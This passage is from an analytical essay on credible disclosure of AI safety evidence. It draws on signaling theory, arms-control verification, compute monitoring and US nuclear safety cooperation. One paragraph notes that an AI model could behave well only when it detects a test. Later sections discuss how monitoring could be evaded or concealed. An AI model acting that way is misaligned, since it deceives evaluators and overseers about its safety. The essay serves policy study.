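When a quarter of developers have no evidence, another quarter hide theirs, so half of the industry is silent. Even slight doubt about whether a silent developer has evidence protects the worst performers. If only one developer in a hundred has no evidence, roughly one in eleven of the others can hide theirs and pass as having none.

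A regulator could therefore improve disclosure without ordering anyone to publish. If every developer had to run a particular test, and everyone knew it, silence about the result would be much more damaging to a developer. Kolt and colleagues were right to worry that disclosure duties discourage testing, because a developer that avoids the test can honestly say it has nothing to report. Jiang's slides suggest that bad news from other sources, such as competitors, can also prompt a firm to disclose its own, because outsiders then find it harder to believe the firm knew nothing.

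Both exceptions assume that a developer with good results wants others to know about them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) drops this assumption and studies senders who would do worse if the receiver knew everything about them. For instance, a regulator that learned exactly how much safety work a developer could afford might demand all of it. In some equilibria of the paper's model, a sender who can offer checkable evidence ends up worse off than one who can't, and the paper concludes that the effects of giving one side this ability are hard to predict.

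### Which account fits which information

Cost has opposite effects in the two theories. In Kydd's and Spence's models, it makes an action informative, provided that the cost differs between types. When evidence can be checked, cost leads the worst developers to withhold it. A secure reading room, where officials could examine test records without copying them, would lower the cost of disclosure. That would be an improvement under the theory of checkable evidence because more developers would open their records, but in the signaling models opening them would also become a weaker signal.

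Whether disclosure needs to be costly depends on whether the receiver can check the particular thing it wants to know. Outsiders can rerun many safety tests on a model once they have access to it. A rival that receives a jailbreak can try it within minutes, so the sender doesn't need to sacrifice anything to be believed. But no document proves that a developer will refrain from exploiting a rival's openness next year, so the rival has to judge that from how the developer behaves when it has something to lose. A pause in training can be only partly checked, because computing records could show that the work stopped but not that it won't resume.

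The unravelling argument applies poorly to incidents. Unravelling begins when the developer with the best evidence discloses it, but a developer that has had no incidents usually has nothing to publish, because it would have to prove that something never happened. Unless someone else can inspect the logs, a developer concealing a serious failure looks the same as one with a clean record. A voluntary report of an incident that nobody else would have discovered is therefore more interesting as a costly signal than as verified evidence.

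### Showing only the favourable tests

Safety evidence usually consists of many results, and a developer can publish some truthfully and leave out the rest. In Milgrom's framework, a seller that has several pieces of evidence but can show only some of them will show the best. A reader who knows that a developer ran twenty tests and published five can at least infer that the other fifteen went no better than the weakest of the five.

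In a 1994 model by Hyun Song Shin, which Jiang also explains, the reader doesn't know how many results the firm has. The firm's best policy is to publish all the good news and suppress the bad, which Shin calls "sanitization". Suppose, for example, that a model is equally likely to have any of six safety grades, and that for each grade there is a 50 per cent chance that its developer has a test showing whether the model reaches it. The developer announces that its model reaches at least grade 3. A reader who assumes that the developer has published everything will think grades 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally likely, and expect an average of 4.5. But the developer would have published a better result if it had one, and a reader who realises this will put the chance of exactly grade 3 at 53 per cent and the average at 3.7.

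Test results are harder to interpret when the developer can keep running tests until it gets a result it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that performs one public experiment and may then perform others in private. In the paper's example, the receiver chooses among three actions. For AI, the receiver could be a regulator that blocks a model if the chance that it is safe is below one third, allows full release if the chance is above two thirds, and allows a limited release in between.

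Suppose the public test leaves a one-half chance that the model is safe, which is enough for a limited release. The developer can then privately run a second test that shows for certain whether the model is safe. If the model is safe, the developer publishes the result and gets a full release. If it is unsafe, the developer says nothing and hopes to keep the limited release. A regulator that expects this will become suspicious when no second result appears, even if the developer never ran a second test. The developer would be better off if it could commit to not running one.

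Dai and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments the sender can run. The sender can then run that many and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. They had the drug industry in mind. Merck delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only about 41 per cent did so within the one-year deadline. AI developers are probably harder to police this way, since an extra run of a safety test usually costs far less than an extra drug trial and outsiders have little idea how many a developer could run. Registering tests in advance would help with those tests, but an evaluator would need the developer's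 full records to rule out unregistered ones.

### Passing a test without being safe

Even a complete set of results misleads if a product can pass the test without having the quality the test is supposed to measure. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, mentions the scandal as a reminder that safety is hard to verify even in technologies much narrower than AI. It also warns that a company could deceive auditors by choosing which model to show them. An AI model that behaved well only when it detected a test could also pass without being safe, and its developer might not know.

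In these cases the test result is authentic, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If half of all models are safe and four in ten of the unsafe ones can also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is safe only from 50 to 71 per cent. Unravelling does not help, because every developer with a pass will publish it.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to work out what better evidence would require, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Their report came out of a workshop in April 2019, when dozens of organisations had announced ethical principles for AI and outsiders had few ways to tell whether they followed them. The group, which included researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain, wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. They pointed out that airline passengers rely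 on the laws, technologies and institutions that support safety rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about it.

The report recommended ten mechanisms. Several would produce evidence that might not otherwise exist:

- red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws
- bounties for people who discover bias or safety problems
- shared records of incidents
- audit trails, which record how a developer built and used a system
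- research on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside
- precise measurement of the computing power used in a project

A good audit trail would make it hard for a developer to claim that it had no evidence, which would lower Dye's *q*. Outside auditing reduces the cost *c*, since an auditor with secure access can confirm a claim without giving trade secrets to a rival. Secure hardware and privacy-preserving machine learning would support claims about how a developer protects data, and public money for academic computing would let researchers test companies' claims themselves. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that people cannot verify every important claim, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers reasons to behave well.

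Six years later, auditing was still immature. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When assessors did see private information, developers substantially influenced the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors published. Such a developer can still select the evidence, and it also benefits from having the results appear under someone else's name. The paper calls for auditors to have deep and secure access throughout a system's development, which embedded evaluators are also meant to have.

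In an essay written before the 2024 US presidential election, Brundage sets a broader aim. He wants outsiders to have high confidence that a developer won't accidentally cause a catastrophe or let others steal its technology and cause one, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. On intentions, he wants them to know that the developer has no plans to harm anyone, and to be able to see a change of plan early enough to respond. He accepts that full verifiability may sometimes be too much to require. He argues for urgent research into credible signals, followed by high-profile trials, because developers that can't tell whether their rivals are taking precautions will be tempted to neglect their own.

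Some of Brundage's suggestions would make disclosure less costly, such as having neutral auditors vouch for a claim without releasing the underlying evidence, or requiring every company to share the same information so that none takes the commercial risk alone. He also suggests that each side share information step by step in return for what the other shares, but Haynes and Yoder's work on reciprocity gives reason to doubt that this would reveal much about intentions. His proposal for an international system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims looks more promising. It would make claims more believable without making honest disclosure much more costly, because the extra risk would fall mainly on companies that lie. Brundage cautions that it could also encourage people to leak sensitive technology or invent accusations.

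### Disclosure on conditions

The trade-off between transparency and security can also lead a party to withhold checkable evidence. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country proposes a division, and the second can accept it or fight. The second country knows whether its army is strong and could prove it by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, the first country won't risk a sneak attack, because each place is equally likely to be the weak point and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know which place to attack.

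A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks its opponent is unlikely to be strong, it makes an offer that a strong opponent will reject, and the two go to war. Unravelling fails here even though inspection is free and everyone knows that the evidence exists. A developer that could prove that its safeguards are good only by exposing their gaps would be in a similar position.

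DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other party's device. It reveals its owner's information only if the other device will also reveal information and then act as agreed. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other party. The strong country can now admit inspectors, because its device would refuse them if their government had kept the option of a sneak attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it, including the efficient ones, which nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

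Two programs that each wait for the other's decision might never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by making each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If that probability is 1 per cent, a cheating program can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

The paper says that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that its result requires. A party would have to prove that the program it shared controls its behaviour, and the other side might learn the secret by reading the code. The paper suggests that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box to inspect one another, and that the box could erase its contents if a copy tried to send out forbidden information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing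 source code may be impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which AI agents that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived.

Two companies could get part of the benefit from an intermediary that collected both safety files before releasing either, so that neither had to go first. But the intermediary could not control what each company did with the other's file afterwards, which is the danger in the example of the two countries.

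### When a private reassurance leaks

A developer can choose whom to tell, but may not be able to keep the exchange private. The working paper *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) studies leaks in a model of two groups whose members meet generation after generation. A normal group prefers peace if it expects peace, and a bad group always fights. Each older member remembers only whether its last opponent seemed to attack, and sometimes remembers wrongly. Before acting, the older member can send the other side a costly private reassurance. Bad groups occasionally send one too, so the message is not fully convincing.

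Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that conflict between normal groups starts less often when reassurances stay private, but only if the message is costly enough that normal senders go on to keep the peace. Reassurances don't shorten a conflict that has already begun, which ends only when someone mistakes an attack for restraint.

If there is any chance of a leak, the public may learn that a reassurance led to peace, after which everyone expects peace and keeps it, or that one ended in conflict, after which everyone expects conflict and fights permanently. The paper therefore favors private channels unless institutions can persuade people to build on a single public success.

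They also argue that leaked failures make conflicts last longer, but the proof is weak. It covers reassurances that require little sacrifice, after which even normal senders attack, and it assumes that receivers sometimes hold back anyway, although a receiver that understood the situation would not. The possibility of permanent conflict is better supported, because in this game expecting an attack is reason enough to fight.

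This model applies most directly to reassurances that rivals have to take on trust, because the groups in it have no evidence to show each other. Suppose a developer privately sends a rival an account of a failed safeguard, and the rival uses it to win over customers. If other developers find out, they may stop sending such accounts, even to rivals that would have used them well. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how recipients may use information could help prevent this, as long as members believe that recipients will keep to them.

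## When does openness make rival states less secure?

Limits on how a recipient may use information depend on enforcement. Companies can enforce them through contracts and courts, but hostile states have little recourse against each other. A government that admits foreign inspectors therefore has to consider what the inspectors' government might do with everything they see, including things unrelated to the agreement.

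Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is states' worry that openness will make them less secure. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons. Scholars often say rivals fail to do this because they fear secret cheating. But a state can end that fear by giving the other side enough access, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

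### Two conditions for a deal

In the model, state B may arm and state A monitors it. In each period, A either takes costly action against B, such as attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of what they dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still invest in weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone can see the new weapons. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Spies and satellites give A some chance of detecting it even when B is closed, and inspectors increase that chance.

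Openness also changes what would happen in a conflict. Inspectors may learn where B's forces are weak, so A can expect to do better in a war or an arms race, and B worse.

Take first a deal in which B stays closed. A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The most it can offer is the surplus *S*, which is what the two states together save by having a deal. Let *G* be B's gain from new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and let δ be the present value of one unit received next period. The deal can hold only if

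δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since A finds out when the weapons appear or when it detects a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain.

For illustration, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.2, *k* 0.1, *G* 5 and *S* 2. The condition becomes 0.36 + 1.44τ ≥ 0.8, so τ must be at least about 0.31, which means A's intelligence services have to detect nearly one failed attempt in three. If B's chance of success were 0.3, or its gain from arming were 7, they would have to detect more than half (about 0.56 either way). Weapons that a state can build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance of power, therefore need closer monitoring.

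If spies and satellites fall short, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Such an open deal has to meet a similar detection requirement and also a security condition. A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement:

1 + δ*W* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here *W* is what A expects from a conflict while B is open, *N* is what B expects once it has new weapons, and *C* is what B gets without a deal. The right side is the total value at stake over all periods, which is 10 in the example. Suppose that a conflict without inspections would bring A 6 and B 2, and that new weapons would be worth 7 to B. These values match the surplus of 2 and the gain of 5. The condition is then 3.6 + 0.9*W* ≤ 10, so *W* can be at most about 7.1. If inspections raised A's prospects in a conflict from 6 to 7.5, no open deal would be possible, however reliably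 they detected cheating. A total of 10 would not be enough to keep A from attacking and also keep B from shutting the inspectors out and arming.

Openness can also make a deal need more monitoring. If openness gave A 7 and left B with 1, B would have more to gain from new weapons, and the required chance of detection would rise from 0.31 to 0.43.

Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. They prove that without the trade-off, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. B could then prove its compliance, and A would not have to trust it. With the trade-off, B needs some assurance that A won't exploit what it learns, which inspections of B can't provide.

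The trade-off is worse when the controlled activity is small, quick or close to other secrets. Inspectors could check a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons, at a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons. A state with a free press and civilian-owned factories has less to lose from inspections than one that keeps most of its affairs secret.

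### Why Iraq refused

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States kept demanding more access for weapons inspectors, and Iraq kept obstructing them. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end Iraq's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Spies and satellites could not have established whether Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States, but it was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits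 to coordinate with coup plotters. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors investigating the programmes would have learned about his bodyguards.

On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites connected with the security office. Those were also good places to hide weapons, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that Iraq feared for the regime's safety, but the tapes make that fear hard to dismiss.

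Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be refusing in order to protect the regime. The officials' reasoning resembles unravelling, in which a party's silence is a sign that it has the worst evidence. This inference fails when an innocent party has almost as much reason to refuse as a guilty one. Suppose officials had thought Iraq equally likely to be armed or disarmed, and had expected it to refuse 90 per cent of the time if armed and 80 per cent of the time if disarmed. A refusal should then have raised their estimate that Iraq was armed from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

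In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman similarly note that without a deal in their model, B stays closed even though A already knows that B will arm. B has no intention left to hide and stays closed only to protect itself in case of a conflict.

Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is harder to accept. If Washington wanted to remove Saddam whatever he did about weapons, full access would mainly have helped it do so. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that inspectors could have proved Iraq was disarmed, but the group did its work after the invasion, when the regime could no longer keep anyone out. Fear of exploitation also can't fully explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s, when it was still hiding real programmes.

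### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns, so the Washington and London naval treaties had no inspections.

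Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up at short notice. Limits on these forces would have needed inspectors. Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that inspections could work, but Britain resisted being inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the model, only a rival exploits what inspectors see, but Britain was also worried about what France would think. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and it feared that inspections would show the French that the promise was worthless.

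American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would put more American secrets at risk. By early 1963 the two governments were trying to ban all nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

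American analysts believed that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find new targets for a first strike. But according to the Coe and Vaynman appendix, Washington also sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse. Such offers were weak evidence that the United States was willing to be inspected, since they let it look open without having to admit anyone.

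In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, partly because neither really wanted the inspections it would have required. By the time of the SALT I agreement in the 1970s, satellites could count missile silos, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections. The negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could not reliably see the missiles themselves. Satellite monitoring may not fully explain the different outcomes, since a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

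The second pair concerned intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The Soviet factory that made the banned SS-20 missile also made the SS-25, a similar-looking missile that the treaty would allow. American negotiators later proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes radiation detectors, developed for the same treaty, that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions.

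Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, concluding that their generals were resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This weakens the case for treating Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors as a costly signal, since a government that thinks inspections are safe gives up little by allowing them. Giving up the missiles themselves was a clearer costly signal.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That shows the disputes they chose were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

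### Which technologies states can inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why the trade-off varies between technologies. They ask whether an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy have integrated it. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is widely used, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets.

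| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses are easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: states agreed limits with few difficulties over information | Warships and combat aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military uses are hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: states agreed almost nothing |

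Nuclear fuel plants are useful for both electricity and bombs, but they are separate from most other military and industrial activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology. They accepted inspections partly because proof that West Germany wasn't building a bomb gave Moscow less reason to attack.

Anti-satellite weapons are the worst case, and negotiations over them failed three times. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. By the 1980s, satellites also supported so much military and commercial work that American officials considered inspections an unacceptable risk.

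This group contains only five of the twenty-four technologies that Vaynman and Volpe examined, and they used their own judgment to decide where each belonged. The only agreement in the group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system. Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defensive research also helped to block such a system, so the nature of the technology only partly explains its absence.

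### Exposing someone else's violation

If a state publishes evidence that another state is cheating, the cheater may work out which spy or satellite supplied it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they extend the argument to commercially sensitive information.

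Publicising a violation can also weaken the rule that the state is trying to defend. According to Carnegie and Carson in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, other states learn that violations are more common than they had thought and see more clearly how the violation threatens them, which gives them two reasons to stop complying. A government that understands this will publicise some violations and keep quiet about others, so outsiders cannot assume that few accusations mean few violations.

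As a remedy, Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can analyse secret evidence and act on it without circulating it. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, they test this idea with data on intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could also receive evidence from the inspected state and report only whether that state had complied. But the CIA had infiltrated an international body that inspected Iraq. A confidential channel therefore makes disclosure safer only if both sides believe it can keep out their adversaries.

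### Monitoring AI computation

Governments that wanted to limit or track frontier AI could start with the computing power used to train it. Large data centres need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed body would compare these with chip inventories and investigate discrepancies.

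He places data centres between missile silos and biotechnology because they are visible, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and weapons programmes. Someone checking whether a training run stayed below the limit might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and how a laboratory organised its most valuable work. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI as a whole. They expect verification to require access to the inner workings of AI systems and expect states to refuse it, so they suggest that states agree on rules about behaviour instead. Counting computation requires less access, but it also reveals less about what a model can do.

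Unilateral monitoring would avoid the trade-off, as satellites did for missile silos. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop it for AI computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The figure comes from one study, and the paper says active concealment needs more research. It also doesn't resolve how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

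Measurements at a declared site also have limits. A power meter appeals to the inspected side because it reveals little about a model, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared computation took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, which would provide raw evidence of how its owner used them. The proposal does not cover undeclared clusters. A verifier would need several such methods, which together would reveal more than any one alone.

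In *AI Verification*, Ben Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Arms control offers some support, since the missile sensor did roughly this. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, offers a more cautious lesson. It found that the intensity of verification only partly followed a weapon's risk, and it suggests that less intrusive measures are most likely to transfer to AI.

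Better monitoring tools can also make the trade-off worse. Vaynman explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a state will tolerate a more powerful instrument only if it can confirm what the instrument collects. Daley describes how AI could turn this into a cycle. A laboratory's records of chip use might look harmless today, but a later AI system could combine them with satellite images, hiring data and publications to work out the laboratory's research schedule. A government that expects this will hand over less. Its rival will be less sure that it is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the first government more worried about spying.

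Domestic opponents can speed up the cycle. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody could verify the agreement. Daley also concedes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

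Daley's main proposal is a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies begin testing such systems before negotiating positions harden, to measure what each detects and leaks. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. But Daley writes that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier computing can achieve this separation against a hostile state.

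## What happened when the United States shared nuclear safety technology?

The United States has had to decide whether to give its rivals information that would make their nuclear weapons safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). American officials shared basic technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and more complex technology with Russia from 1994. They withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

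### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The earliest were little more than combination locks. Later ones are built deep into the weapon's electronics, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. An environmental sensing device keeps a warhead from arming until it detects the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch, so a warhead dropped during transport stays unarmed.

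A missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer could have hit an American city, and American leaders might have taken it for the start of a war. Locks on Soviet weapons therefore protected Americans too, whatever the Soviet government intended. This made offering the locks weak evidence of American intentions, because a government that planned to exploit the Soviet Union would also have wanted Soviet missiles under firm control.

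### Telling Moscow about the idea

The Kennedy administration could share the basic technology by talking about it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this sharing was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and because Americans could explain the early locks without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

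The Soviet Union also had little to fear from hidden American tampering if it received only a description, because its own engineers would build any lock. It is less clear how much the Soviet military's later controls drew on what it heard.

### Pakistan and the kill switch

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon. David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that Washington had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money bought equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The administration also considered sharing permissive action links, but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that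 would let Washington disable the weapons.

According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers also worried that better control over launches might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

### China's long courtship

RAND attributes the failures with both Pakistan and China partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997, gives a more complicated account of the Chinese case in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He recalls that China asked for help with permissive action links in the early 1980s, when it let a former director of the laboratory visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. The US Department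 of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. That reading was questionable, because the treaty's ban on assistance is aimed at states that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and China had tested one in 1964.

In 1990 China took a considerable risk by admitting five more Americans to Lop Nur and other weapons sites, knowing that three of them were associated with intelligence analysis. The United States declined to take a similar risk four years later, when a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return and the Department of Energy refused. China's openness also had limits. Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994 and learned only later that the laboratory had conducted a nuclear test that week.

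Hecker and his colleagues believed that China relied on strict handling procedures to keep its nuclear weapons safe, because it had not designed much safety into them. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around the core goes off by accident at a single point. His Chinese hosts particularly wanted to work on weapon safety, and he recommended including it in an exchange programme between the two countries' laboratories.

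The State Department limited the programme to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Most officials in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The most important joint activity was a week-long demonstration of ways to protect and account for nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

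In early 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). China's weapons establishment then suspended contact with the American laboratories. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but thought China had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel also noted that contact between the laboratories might be valuable for safety.

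When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Hecker's Chinese contacts said that many people in China believed the committee's accusations, and that the country's weapons pioneers had felt humiliated even in front of family and friends. These scientists wanted an acknowledgement that they had been partners and not thieves, whereas a Pakistani general might have feared sabotage.

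### Working alongside the Russians

In December 1994, the United States and Russia signed an agreement that set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, through which their weapons laboratories shared unclassified technical information. Ding treats this as a successful transfer of complex technology and follows it until 2007. The two sides already knew each other, because American and Soviet scientists had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, and Hecker had first visited the main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992.

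Hecker began with fundamental science, which he considered the best way to build a working relationship, and then moved to more sensitive subjects. The Russian military remained wary of exposing its weapons, and disputes over American access to warhead storage sites delayed some security improvements for years. Even so, the laboratories kept working together on subjects the Chinese programme never reached.

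### Why contact may have to come first

Ding attributes the different outcomes to the complexity of the technology. An engineer who hears that a weapon can have a coded lock may be able to design one. A modern safety system is much harder to reproduce from a description, because building it takes tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers have to work together to pass this knowledge on, and they have to discuss how the safety system fits into the weapon, which may show a rival how the weapon works or how to defeat it. Here the transparency–security trade-off exposes the party giving help as well as the one receiving it.

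Ding concludes that before the two sides can begin sharing complex technology, their engineers need regular contact. Sharing therefore requires trust and may also build it.

A simple calculation, which is not Ding's, shows why complexity matters. Suppose the sender gains *b* when its rival's weapons become safer, and loses *L* if the rival exploits what it learns. If *t* is the sender's trust in the rival, sharing is worthwhile when

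*b* > (1 − *t*)*L*.

Suppose *b* is 1. If exploitation would cause a loss of only 0.5, as with a description of a basic lock, the sender should share even with no trust. If the loss would be 4, trust has to be above 0.75. Contact can raise trust, and it can also reduce the possible loss, because engineers who know each other's work are better at judging what they can safely leave out. If they cut the loss from 4 to 2, the required trust falls to 0.5.

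But a government that encourages years of contact to build trust may be giving away its most durable knowledge first. Hecker believes that Chinese visitors were less interested in American weapons than in how American laboratories did science. Knowledge of how to run a good laboratory stays useful for longer than facts about a particular weapon, which soon become outdated. China later rebuilt its weapons establishment along similar lines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing them. Much of that knowledge came through universities and Chinese scientists returning from abroad, so it would be wrong to blame the small laboratory programme.

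### Proliferation and politics

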